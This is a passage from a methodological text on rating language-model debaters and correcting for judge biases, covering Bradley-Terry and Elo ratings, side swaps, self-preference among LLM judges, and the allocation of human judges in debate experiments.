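Lech Mazur's public LLM Debate Benchmark combines ratings of this kind with matching. Two models debate the same topic twice, swapping sides, and a panel of three models judges the debates. The benchmark summarises the results as Bradley–Terry ratings. Neither correction can replace the other, because swapping sides corrects for one side of a topic being easier to argue, while the ratings correct for the strength of the opponents.

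### Adding speaking order and sides

A Bradley–Terry rating corrects only for what the model contains. If some debaters open more often or get the easier side more often, plain ratings treat this as strength. Davidson and Beaver's order term solves the first problem, and a side term for each topic solves the second:

log-odds that i beats j = βᵢ − βⱼ + γz + δₜx

The codes z and x have the same meanings as before, with i in place of A, and the side effect δₜ has its own value for each topic t.

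In this invented tournament, three models debate one topic. Each row covers 90 debates and lists the slot and side of the first model named.

| Row | Debaters | Slot | Side | Wins for first model named | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A against B | first | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| 2 | A against B | second | 2 | 30 | 1/2 |
| 3 | B against C | first | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| 4 | B against C | first | 2 | 60 | 2 |
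| 5 | A against C | second | 1 | 72 | 4 |
| 6 | A against C | second | 2 | 45 | 1 |

Model B won 230 of its 360 debates (64%), model A won 207 (58%) and model C won 103 (29%). Every pair met equally often, so plain Bradley–Terry ratings also rank B first. But B often spoke first, while A mostly spoke second and usually argued side 2.

The first four rows are enough to find the four unknowns:

1. Only the speaking slot changes between rows 1 and 2. The odds fall from 2 to 1/2, a difference of 1.39 in log-odds, which equals 2γ. So γ is 0.69.
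2. Only the side changes between rows 3 and 4. The odds fall from 8 to 2, which again is a difference of 1.39, so δ is also 0.69.
3. In row 1, the log-odds of 0.69 equal βA − βB + γ − δ. The last two terms cancel, so A is 0.69 stronger than B.
4. In row 3, the log-odds of 2.08 equal βB − βC + γ + δ, so B is 0.69 stronger than C.

A is therefore the strongest. The result can be checked against rows 5 and 6, where the predicted odds for A against C, 4 and 1, match those observed. Real counts would not fit so exactly, and the experimenter would estimate all the terms together. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a software package that can include an order effect and other effects specific to each contest.

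Fitting a separate side term for every topic can bias the estimate of θ. If only one pair debates, with two side-swapped debates per topic, ordinary maximum likelihood estimates θ as the logarithm of the ratio of outright wins, which is twice the correct value. For Mixtral's 8 to 1 victory over Llama-2-7b, it would give 2.08 instead of 1.04. The error arises because each side term is estimated from only two debates. In a large round robin, many pairs debate each topic and can share one side term, so the error is much smaller.

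Schedules can also reduce the need for an order term. Sports leagues face the same problem with home and away games, and *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997) reviews round robins that arrange them evenly. With an odd number of models, each can open against exactly half of its opponents. This balances the opening slot over the whole tournament, though not within any pair.

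### Elo, TrueSkill and the arrival of a new model

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same formula on another scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The traditional method updates a player's rating after every game by K(S − E), where S is the result (1 for a win and 0 for a loss), E is the expected result and K is a step size. If two players start at 1,500 with K = 32 and each wins one game, the winner of the second game finishes about three points ahead.

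Giving recent results more weight makes sense for people, whose strength changes. A fixed version of a language model does not improve between debates, so the order of its results should not matter. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) therefore fitted Elo ratings to all the results at once in *CodeClash*, a benchmark in which models write programs that compete with each other. When they resampled the data, the order of any two models stayed the same more than 98% of the time. An overall rating can still hide differences between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first overall but fourth in poker. A debate rating can similarly hide differences between topics.

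TrueSkill tracks each player's estimated skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after each match. It also handles contests with more than two players, which is why Yang and colleagues used it for their six-player games.

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* recommends TrueSkill for another reason, namely that its scores barely moved when the fine-tuned Llama joined the eleven reference models:

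| Model | Bradley–Terry before | Bradley–Terry after | TrueSkill before | TrueSkill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 1963 | 1981 | 492.0 | 489.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1881 | 1904 | 468.1 | 468.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1243 | 1271 | 326.3 | 326.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1015 | 1039 | 281.7 | 281.8 |

Nearly all of the large apparent change in the Bradley–Terry scores comes from the choice of zero point. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so the software has to fix the average, which it set at 1,500 both before and after the new model was added. The new model scored 1,244, so the other eleven scores rose by about 23 points each to keep the average at 1,500.

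The gaps between models are a better test of stability, and TrueSkill has no advantage there. DeepSeek's lead over Claude fell from 82 to 77 under Bradley–Terry, a change equal to 0.5% of the gap between the top and bottom models. Under TrueSkill it fell from 23.9 to 21.2, or 1.3% of that gap. Fixing the score of one reference model, such as Mistral 7B, would keep the published Bradley–Terry scores almost unchanged. Bradley–Terry can handle missing pairings too, as long as the results connect all the models.

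### Ties

The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each model, but the basic Bradley–Terry formula gives ties no probability. Davidson added them in 1970 by making the chances of a win for model i, a win for model j and a tie proportional to πᵢ, πⱼ and ν√(πᵢπⱼ). A larger ν makes ties more common. If ν is 0.5, two equal models tie 20% of the time, while models with strengths of 9 and 1 tie 13% of the time. When a debate isn't tied, the odds that i won are still πᵢ to πⱼ, as in the basic formula.

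Several extensions suit particular kinds of verdict. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) treats a tie as the middle of a scale from strong preference for one option to strong preference for the other, which would let the analysis use a judge's margins. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends Davidson's method to choices among more than two items. Glickman's model lets the frequency of ties depend on the strength of the players.

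Another option is to forbid ties, but undecided debates must then go to one side. Giving them to Pro, as in the benchmark with eleven models, keeps the ranking fair but inflates the official answer's win rate. Allowing ties can also distort results. In the experiments by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, a judge that could declare a tie showed more position bias and less consistent preferences.

### Cycles

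Every rating system of this kind ranks the models in a single order, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If each of those win rates is 60%, Bradley–Terry gives the three models equal ratings and predicts a 50% win rate in every match. An experimenter cannot detect this problem from the ratings alone and should compare the predicted win rate for each pair with the actual one.

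Some cycles arise by chance. If three models are equally good and chance decides the winner of each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Eleven models form 165 groups of three, so a tournament between eleven equally good models would produce about 41 cycles. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* reports only one marginal violation of a consistent order when both roles are combined, and a few more when each role is taken separately. Its models therefore differed clearly in strength, which makes adaptive insertion reasonable for new models that are not too close in strength to their neighbours.

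The judge can also cause cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent preferences among three models on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest share when the models were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the share was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. Showing the answers in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced these inconsistencies by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo. After averaging over all instructions, the researchers found no complete cycles among the 20 models.

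A consistent order doesn't guarantee that the odds multiply. In a second experiment from *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, five models debated 448 graduate-level science questions and formed no cycles. Llama 4 Scout beat Llama 3.1 8B 78% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B beat Phi-4 Multimodal 83% of the time. Multiplying these odds gives Scout a predicted win rate of 95% against Phi, but its actual rate was 87%. With almost 900 debates per pair, chance is an unlikely explanation. One cause could be questions that favor one side. If one side were unbeatable on a quarter of the questions, even a perfect debater would win only 87.5% of debates after swapping sides. Scout also judged these debates, so its own preferences may have affected the figures.

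Real cycles would mean that some models are particularly good against certain opponents, for example because one exploits unsupported claims and another makes many of them. More debates would not remove such a cycle, and no single rating could describe it. The average win rate against a named set of opponents would still be well defined, but adding or removing an opponent could change the ranking. The experimenter should therefore publish the results for every pair alongside the ratings.

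## Keeping the judge from deciding the comparison

Ratings are calculated from verdicts without correcting for the judge's own preferences, which can decide a close comparison. The judge may favour the text shown first or the debater labelled B. It may favour one side of the topic, such as banning cars from cities, before reading the debate. Or it may favour one model's text, whatever that model argues and wherever the text appears. Swapping the models' positions, labels and sides cancels the first two preferences but not the third.

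### What swaps cancel

In the earlier equation, θ and δ included the judge's preferences. For a simultaneous debate that the judge reads in both orders, we can write them separately:

logit P(judge picks A) = θ + μ + (δ + σ)x + ρr

As before, x is +1 if A defends side 1 and −1 if it defends side 2. The new code r is +1 if the judge sees A's text first and −1 if it sees it second. Three new letters stand for the judge's preferences:

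- ρ (rho) is its preference for the text shown first.
- σ (sigma) is its preference for side 1.
- μ (mu) is its preference for A's text over B's.

Two side-swapped debates, each read in both orders, give four verdicts:

| A's side | A's text | Log-odds that the judge picks A |
|---|---|---|
| side 1 | first | θ + μ + δ + σ + ρ |
| side 1 | second | θ + μ + δ + σ − ρ |
| side 2 | first | θ + μ − δ − σ + ρ |
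| side 2 | second | θ + μ − δ − σ − ρ |

The average is θ + μ. The side and place terms cancel, but μ has a plus sign in every row because A wrote its own speeches in every run. More topics or swaps would only make the estimate of θ + μ more precise.

Even a preference that cancels shrinks the measured gap between the models, just as a lopsided topic does. If θ is 0.5 and the sides are even, a judge with ρ = 2 reduces A's win rate from 62% to 55%.

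### Can a judge bias a symmetric game?

A judge who prefers one debater's prose can bias even a symmetric game, although Moniri and colleagues claim that, because their game is symmetric, "the judge cannot bias the game". Suppose B is the better debater by 0.3, but the judge prefers A's prose by 0.5. By the equation, A's average log-odds are then +0.2, so A wins 55% of the time when the sides are even, and the swaps don't change that.

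Debates between copies of one model can't reveal such a preference, since μ is zero between identical writers.

Moniri and his co-authors have a good reply to this, which is that nobody can measure persuasion without an audience. Human debaters win by convincing the judges in front of them, and part of their skill is knowing what those judges find convincing. People who vote on Chatbot Arena also choose the answer that convinces them, and Moniri's team argues that persuasiveness is the main thing users want from a chatbot. On this view, writing prose that persuades the judge is part of A's skill, so μ isn't a bias and the experiment should measure θ + μ.

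This supports the narrower claim that A is better at persuading GPT-4. Calling A the better debater would require evidence that other judges would agree. Moniri and colleagues concede that a weak judge may reward models for seeming factual when they aren't.

Some evidence suggests that persuasion depends partly on the judge. Khan and colleagues had their debaters write several drafts of each speech and used a second model to choose the most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates more accurately when it had also chosen the drafts than when GPT-4-Base had chosen them. Khan's team attributes this to differences between the two models' preferences. But stronger debaters made all three judges they tested more accurate, so a good part of the skill carries over across judges.

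The reply is least convincing when the judge is related to a debater. GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the nine debaters in Moniri's main experiment, and it won all eight of its pairings. If a judge rates writing like its own as especially clear, a debater that writes the same way gains an advantage without adapting. This can't fully explain GPT-4's success, since GPT-4 also beat Llama-2-13b by 21 topics to 0 with Llama-3-70b as judge, but the advantage could affect closer pairings.

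### Transcript swaps in practice

Khan and colleagues showed their judges each debate in both orders and found that GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias. They had expected GPT-4-Turbo to be unsure whenever its verdict changed with the order. Its average confidence was lower in those cases, but in a quarter of them it was still more than 98% confident. A debate therefore needs to be judged in both orders even when the first verdict is confident.

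A swap works only if the speeches still make sense afterwards. If B writes "Debater A has ignored my evidence" and the swap relabels A as Debater B, the sentence now refers to the wrong debater. The simplest precaution is to tell the debaters to write "my opponent", search the speeches for the debaters' names and letter labels, and rerun any debate that contains them.

Labels can bias the judge just as order can. If the first text is always labelled A and the second B, swapping the texts cancels the judge's preference for a letter along with its preference for a position. If each model keeps its label when the texts are swapped, a preference for one letter favors the same model in both readings and doesn't cancel.

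In a sequential debate, the speeches have to stay in order, but the experimenter can swap the debaters' labels or the order in which the final question names them. Balancing the advantage of speaking last requires a new debate in which the other debater starts.

#### Labels and last words in debates between people

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, measured these preferences separately in late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used written debates between people on debate.org, where readers had voted for a winner. In each debate, Pro supports the motion and Con opposes it.

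In the natural data, the last speaker won with the readers in 67.5% of debates, so a preference for the last speaker would have made a judge look more accurate and gone unnoticed. Liu and his co-authors therefore drew a balanced sample in which Pro and Con each opened and closed equally often, and each won and lost equally often from either position. The sample had 500 debates with three rounds, 500 with four and 300 with five.

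The side that spoke last had won exactly half of these debates, but GPT-3.5 chose it more often. The published counts give these shares:

| Labels for Pro and Con | GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker | GPT-3.5 chose Con |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 64% | 53% |
| P and C | 67% | 54% |
| 1 and −1 | 63% | 76% |
| Pro and Con | 64% | 50% |

The labels barely affected the preference for the last speaker. But relabelling the sides 1 and −1 raised Con's share to 76%, with the same debates and Con in the same place in the prompt. An experimenter who used those labels without a side swap would conclude that opposing a motion is much easier than supporting it.

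In a separate comparison, GPT-3.5 also favoured whichever debater the prompt named second. After Liu and colleagues shuffled both the labels and their order, it still favoured Pro, which looks like a preference for that side of the debate. GPT-4 had similar preferences for labels, position in the prompt and the last speaker, but the preference that remained after shuffling was less obvious.

#### Newer judges

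Judges can still favor an answer because of its position. *Judging the Judges* found very little of this bias in its five judges, but another recent paper, *Who Judges Matters*, found much more. In that paper, reversing the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall, with rates of 42.1% for Qwen 2.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1, 53.4% for Yi 1.5 and 78.8% for Gemma 2.

A reversal rate above 50% can't come from random error alone. If a judge ignores order and picks its preferred answer with probability p on each reading, it picks different winners in the two readings with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If it instead ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q, it picks different winners with probability q² + (1 − q)². For Gemma's reversal rate of 78.8%, q is about 0.88, so most of its verdicts may depend only on the order.

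Counting a reversed comparison as half a win for each model keeps the sample intact. Dropping reversals selects cases by their outcome and gives more weight to the steadier judges. When *Who Judges Matters* dropped them as a check, the estimated preference for a judge's own model family rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points, but the larger figure isn't a better estimate because of this selection and reweighting.

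#### When swapping seems not to work

Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHEPASS*, compared 12 models acting as therapists for simulated clients. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, read two sessions at a time, each from a different model, and saw every pair in both orders. Swapping the order did not remove the judge's bias toward the first session, which won 56.8% of comparisons, against 37.5% for the second.

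They then cut each session into stages and alternated which therapist came first: A's first stage, B's first, B's second, A's second, and so on. This reduced the gap to 1.4 percentage points (47.4% against 46.0%).

Swapping gives each model both places equally often but doesn't change the judge's preference for a place, so counting wins by place will show that preference as clearly as before. The first result therefore doesn't show that the models' ranking was biased, and swapping was probably good enough for ranking them. But Chen and colleagues also used the individual verdicts to train a reward model, which required each verdict to be reliable by itself.

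Their method could also work for simultaneous debates with an even number of rounds. The judge would read A's speech first in half of the rounds and B's first in the other half. This doesn't work for sequential debates, for the same reason that a transcript swap doesn't.

### A judge with opinions

Judges often take a side even on questions that divide people. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected such questions, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems, from ten datasets. Five models answered each question directly, with "debatable" as an option. Two copies of each model then debated the question for three rounds, and a third copy judged the debate in both orders and could declare a tie. On most kinds of question, the models were less neutral as debate judges than when they answered directly.

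They also combined different debaters with different judges. The share of ties depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. That may be right, but a stable share of ties doesn't show that the same side kept winning. Their examples are more direct evidence that the judges held opinions. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, the judges tended to default to "no".

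When two models are compared, swapping sides cancels the effect of the judge's existing opinions about a topic, although debates still provide little information about either model if the judge has effectively made up its mind. The problem is harder in experiments that test whether debate leads judges to the truth, because swapping the debaters doesn't change which answer the judge already believes.

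### A judge that prefers its relatives

Some weak evidence suggests that judges favour debaters similar to themselves. In a round robin of seven models debating answers to grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo as debater, and Llama-2-7b sided most often with Llama-2-13b. Both OpenAI judges ranked Llama-2-7b last, but neither Llama judge did. Khan and colleagues found that changing the judge altered the ranking of their 20 debaters, but saw no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on their own model.

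Moniri's scores are also ambiguous. When Llama-3-70b replaced GPT-4 as judge, Llama-2-13b's margin improved in seven of its eight pairings, as we would expect if a Llama judge favoured Llama debaters. But three of those seven opponents were Llama models and should have benefited too.

#### Separating preference from quality

A judge that often picks its own model isn't necessarily biased, because that model may simply be better. We therefore need to know how often the judge should have picked it. *Who Judges Matters* solves this by comparing judges instead of candidates. Let P(j, c) be the average share of a win that a judge from family j gives to a candidate from family c:

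P(j, c) = ½ + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here b(c) is candidate c's general strength, and g(j, c) is the extra support it gets from judge j. The b terms sum to zero over the candidates. The g terms sum to zero over the candidates for each judge, and over the judges for each candidate.

A good measure of the Qwen judge's bias is its support for Qwen minus the average support that the other three judges give Qwen. With four families, the b terms cancel and this equals 4/3 × g(Qwen, Qwen). The more obvious measure instead subtracts the Qwen judge's average support for the other three families. That equals 4/3 × [b(Qwen) + g(Qwen, Qwen)], so a strong candidate makes its own judge look biased.

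| Family | Support from own judge | Average support from the other judges | Corrected preference | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Gemma | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 0 points |
| Llama | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 6 points |

The Yi judge favored Yi's answers, giving them half the wins when the other judges gave them 42%. An even split looks impartial on its own, but it was even only because Yi's answers were weak.

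All four preferences are statistically significant. They persisted after controlling for which answer human readers preferred, although this check covered only 248 comparisons. No judge read its own output, so the figures measure only preference for a model family. The judges read ordinary answers, but the same method would suit a debate tournament in which every judge reads every transcript.

Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict: on average, they gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't show that familiarity causes the preference, since good text might also be easier for a judge to predict.

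*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a different baseline. On questions that the judge's own model answered wrongly, it compares how often the judge votes for that wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. It counts only the excess as self-preference, because a judge confused by a hard question may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. In debates, the experimenter could have the judge's own model and a comparable one each defend the same wrong answer, and count how often each wins.

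*Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead measures self-preference against the verdicts of three outside models that it treats as "gold" judges. It finds that response style and the judge's training data both affect self-preference. But the gold judges may have preferences of their own.

#### Length

A judge that prefers long speeches also gives an advantage in every run to a model that tends to write more. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo rated the longer versions higher. They therefore requested 100 words and rejected any speech with fewer than 70 or more than 150, which removes most of the advantage of length. There is no such simple limit for tone or style, and a rule that removed every difference in style would also remove part of what makes a debater good.

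### Two judges who disagree

Suppose models A and B complete a fully swapped set of debates on many topics, and two judges read all the transcripts. One judge comes from A's family and the other from B's. In this invented example, they rank the models oppositely:

| Judge | A wins | B wins | Log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's family | 65% | 35% | +0.62 |
| From B's family | 40% | 60% | −0.41 |
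| Average | 52.5% | 47.5% | +0.11 |

Both judges read a balanced set, so neither judge's place or side preferences can explain the reversal. A's advantage depends on who is judging.

It is tempting to conclude from the last row that A is slightly better, but this assumes that the two judges are equally biased. Let the first judge add a to A's log-odds and the second subtract b. The results tell us only that θ + a = 0.62 and θ − b = −0.41, which is two equations with three unknowns:

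| Assumption | a | b | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges are equally biased | 0.51 | 0.51 | +0.11 |
| Only A's relative is biased | 1.03 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Only B's relative is biased | 0 | 1.03 | +0.62 |

B is the better debater under the second assumption and A under the other two. The corrected measure from *Who Judges Matters* can't show which is better either. A and B each score 25 points higher with the judge related to them than with the other judge. With only two models, these differences are always equal, because B wins every debate that A loses.

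A third judge would help if it were unrelated to either model, since it would then have no bias toward a relative. If it gave A 41% of the wins, the judge related to A would look like the exception. That conclusion would still depend on the third judge not favoring one of the two styles.

### Choosing the judges

| Design | Effect on the judge's preference for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
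| One fixed judge | Counts it in full as skill | Gives no idea of its size |
| Every judge reads every transcript | Shows how it differs between judges | Can't reveal a preference that all the judges share |
| Judges from outside the debaters' families | Avoids preference for a judge's own family | May leave few capable judges |
| Panel with one combined verdict | Averages out some differences | Depends on who is on the panel |

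A fixed judge is reasonable when the results only need to hold for that judge. For example, a developer may want to know which debater works best with the model that will supervise it. In other cases, a second judge is worth adding.

Using judges from other developers is a good test of whether self-preference explains a result. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 152 opening speeches and compared their scores with those of 152 speeches by expert human debaters. All five judges rated GPT-4.1's speeches higher. The judges included Claude 3.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, so a bias toward models from the judge's own developer can't be the whole explanation.

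Modern models may favour one another's prose. The experiment can't rule this out, because no people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches. But the judges didn't favour all machine-written text. Qwen-72B gave speeches by the much older GPT-2 about 1.5 out of 5, almost two points less than human raters did.

A panel's verdict depends on its members. Suppose three judges decide by majority, each with the win rates from the example above. If their verdicts were independent, A would win 60% of debates with two judges from its own family and one from B's, but 47% with one from its own and two from B's. In *Who Judges Matters*, panels with one judge from the same family as a candidate changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a panel balanced across all four families.

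Even a balanced panel may leave some bias, because the Gemma judge favoured its own family more than the Llama judge favoured its own. Adding judges also helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Asking one judge several times differs from using a panel. Khan and colleagues found that taking the majority of repeated verdicts raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 4 points, and that three votes were enough. Majority voting removes some of the luck in a single verdict, but it can also strengthen a preference. If a biased judge has a 65% chance of picking A on each independent reading, the majority of three readings picks A 72% of the time.

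For ranking models, it is usually best to have several judges from different model families read every transcript, in both orders where the format allows it. The experimenter should publish each judge's win rate for each model and its reversal rate alongside any combined verdict. If A beats B under every judge, including those from B's family, the result is unlikely to come from judges favoring models from their own family. If the winner changes with the judge, the experimenter should state which judge produced each result.

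## Designs with human judges and debaters

A judge model can read every debate in a matched set, in both orders, without remembering any of them. Human judges remember what they have read, so experiments that use them have to give up some of the matching. Human debaters raise the same problem, because someone who defends a car ban and later attacks it will remember what the opponent said in the first debate.

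### Why one person can't judge a whole matched set

Suppose a judge reads a debate in which model A defends the car ban against model B, and is persuaded that the ban is a good idea. When the same judge reads the side-swapped debate, they will probably still favour the ban. If so, they vote for B, which now defends it, and each model has one win. The second verdict may have come from the judge's memory of the first debate and not from the speeches, but the split makes the topic look lopsided and the two models look closer in skill than they are.

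The three student volunteers who checked GPT-4's verdicts for Moniri and colleagues each read both debates on every topic, so the first debate may have influenced how they judged the second. A volunteer who had already formed an opinion about bottled water, for example, had little reason to weigh the arguments again.

Judges also learn with practice. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes people who judge debates on many questions and get feedback on their answers, and says this effectively trains them. Judges may also read less carefully when they are tired. If everyone reads the debates that A opens before those that B opens, practice and fatigue are confounded with speaking order.

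Rotating the reading order across judges balances the effects of practice and fatigue on average, since each kind of debate then comes early and late equally often. It doesn't correct for memory, because judges reading the second debate on a topic already have an opinion about the topic, and no washout period will reliably remove it.

### One debate per judge

Experimenters usually ask each person for a single verdict and assign equal numbers of people to each version of the debate. If the assignment is random, differences between people add noise without favouring either model.

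This design needs a much larger sample. An experimenter would need nearly 400 people per version, or almost 800 for one comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model wins 60% of verdicts in one version and 50% in the other.

As a compromise, each person can judge several topics but only one debate from each matched set. With four topics and four runs per topic, the experimenter can divide the judges into four equal groups. The first group reads run 1 on topic 1, run 2 on topic 2, run 3 on topic 3 and run 4 on topic 4. The second group reads runs 2, 3, 4 and 1 on the same topics, and the other two groups continue the rotation. Every run on every topic gets the same number of readers, nobody reads about the same topic twice, and the experiment needs a quarter as many people as it would if each person judged only one debate. Practice and fatigue can still affect the judgments,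 so the order of the topics should vary too.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

The Brown University experiment with detective stories used the strict version, with one debate per judge. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether rhetoric that exploits known weaknesses in human judgment persuades people regardless of which side is right.

In each of the four stories, one debater accused the true culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original story had suspected that person most among the innocent. Each side gave three speeches: a factual account of the case, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers then produced versions in which one side used one of four techniques:

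- Anchoring presents a fact from the opening as the standard against which the judge should weigh everything later.
- Verbosity makes the case longer by adding a second supporting reason.
- Fallacy oversight relies on the judge missing a logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two options.
- Pro-jargon describes ordinary facts in technical or legal language.

Each of the four stories had one plain debate, plus two variants of each of the four techniques on each side. This makes 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

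To make a manipulated version, the researchers rewrote only the argument and rebuttal of the side using the technique, and kept all the other speeches word for word the same. This matches the two versions unusually closely, but the opponent never responds to the trick. In a live debate, the opponent could point out a fallacy, which is the protection debate is supposed to offer, so these results may overstate how well the techniques would work there.

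The researchers also tested every manipulated debate on six judge models. They kept a debate only if the technique moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and rewrote the others. The experiment therefore measures the effect of rhetoric selected because it had swayed at least one model. This is appropriate for studying a debater trained to win, but not for estimating how much jargon matters in general.

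#### Allocating the judges

The schedule assigned people to each story in cycles of 20. In each cycle, four people read the plain debate and the other 16 each read a different manipulated debate. Five cycles for each of the four stories made 400 people. The team excluded 29 for reading faster than 400 words per minute and two for failing a question about the story, which left 369.

Participants saw the debate but not the original story. They first judged a short practice debate and received feedback, then earned an extra 50 cents if they identified the right side in the main debate. They answered questions about bias only after giving their verdict. Anyone who judged a second main debate would have known to look for tricks, which is a good reason to give each participant only one.

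#### The signed predictor

Liu and colleagues called the side that spoke first side A and fitted one equation to all the verdicts:

logit P(judge picks A) = α + βX

X is +1 if side A uses one of the techniques, −1 if side B does and 0 in a plain debate. A positive β means judges move towards the side manipulating them. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, so the equation predicts that judges pick A 69.3% of the time when A uses a technique and 52.0% when B does. The reported shift is half this gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

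This comparison is well protected against confounding because every technique appeared on both sides of every story. A story's difficulty, its speaking order and the identity of the suspects therefore affect both groups of debates equally.

The plain debates complicate the interpretation:

| Side using a technique | Judges | Judges who picked A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 148 | 66.9% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
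| B | 149 | 49.7% |

Side A did no better with a technique than without one, while side B gained 21 points. The equation assumes that the techniques help both sides equally in log-odds, so it predicts 61.0% for the plain debates instead of the observed 70.8%. This mismatch could be due to chance, since a goodness-of-fit test on these percentages gives p of about 0.06. But 8.6 points is an average over two sides that may have responded very differently, so it is a poor estimate of what either debater would gain by switching from plain argument to rhetoric.

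The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was significant. Because each judge saw only one debate, most techniques had fewer than 40 judges on each side, and a true shift of 8.6 points had only about a one in three chance of reaching significance. The verbosity result could also reflect an extra piece of evidence that the longer speeches contained.

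Few judges recognised the manipulation. In manipulated debates, 55% reported noticing some bias, but so did 49% in the plain ones. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side had voted for it less often than the rest (48% compared with 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising bias may lead people to discount an argument. But judges answered the question about bias after their verdict, so they may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

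### Speaking order or an easier story?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second (p < 0.001). In the plain debates, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial order effect and write that, because they balanced speaking order, "positional effects can be estimated without confounding".

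The balancing ensured that the debater who spoke first was not systematically the one who was right. But each story had only one speaking order, so speaking order is completely confounded with the choice of story.

In the earlier equation, the log-odds of a correct verdict in story t are δₜ + γz, where δₜ is the advantage of the culprit's accuser in log-odds and z is +1 if that debater speaks first and −1 if they speak second. The four stories provide four accuracy rates, but there are five unknowns (four values of δₜ and one γ). More judges would make the rates more precise, but the equations would still have no unique solution.

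Accuracy did differ a great deal between stories. The first column of percentages in this table covers the judges who explained their verdicts, about two thirds of the total:

| Story | Correct side spoke | Judges correct | Models correct on the plain debate | Readers who thought the culprit guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | first | 72% | 3 of 6 | 82% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | first | 66% | 2 of 6 | 58% |
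| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | second | 51% | 5 of 6 | 88% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | second | 29% | 3 of 6 | 66% |

The last two stories had the same speaking order, yet their accuracy differs by 22 points, as much as the supposed order effect. Differences between stories can therefore be large enough to produce the whole result. If order had no effect, and the experimenter had chosen at random which two stories the correct side would open, both easier stories would have been in that group one time in six. The p-value is very small because the analysis treats the 369 judges as independent evidence about order, when the comparison is between only four stories, two with each speaking order.

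The last two columns support a real order effect. They come from people who read the original stories on a mystery website and from the six judge models. On average, neither group found the stories where the correct side spoke first easier than the others, and both found the leprechaun story the easiest of the four. But the website readers saw the whole story instead of a debate about it, and the judge models may have order effects of their own. The first speaker probably had some advantage with these human judges, but its size is unknown.

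Liu and colleagues also report that judges picked the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. These figures don't add independent evidence, because side A accused the same suspect in every version of a story. They again mix the advantage of speaking first with the plausibility of A's accusation.

#### What both orders would show

Running each story in both orders would show whether speaking order or the stories themselves caused the gap in accuracy. If accuracy on the briefcase story rose from 29% to about 50% when the correct side spoke first, and accuracy on the quarterback story fell by a similar amount when the correct side spoke second, speaking order would explain the gap. If accuracy on each story stayed the same, the stories would explain it. A result in between would show how much each contributed, and whether the order effect is larger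 in some stories than in others.

This would probably not require new speeches. The debaters wrote their opening accounts and arguments independently, and each rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opponent's case instead of the opponent's words. Unlike most sequential debates, these should therefore still make sense if an experimenter swaps the two speeches within each stage, after checking them for references to "Side A" or "Side B".

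Only about 80 judges in each order would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 63% against 41%. Showing the exchanged version to half of the original 400 people would have provided more than enough judges without recruiting anyone else.

### Asking judges before and after

A judge who sees only one debate can still serve as their own control if the experimenter asks for their opinion before and after it. Carro and colleagues did this with 507 people across five experiments in their 2026 comparison of human and AI judges. They gave each person only one debate to avoid "cross-debate contamination".

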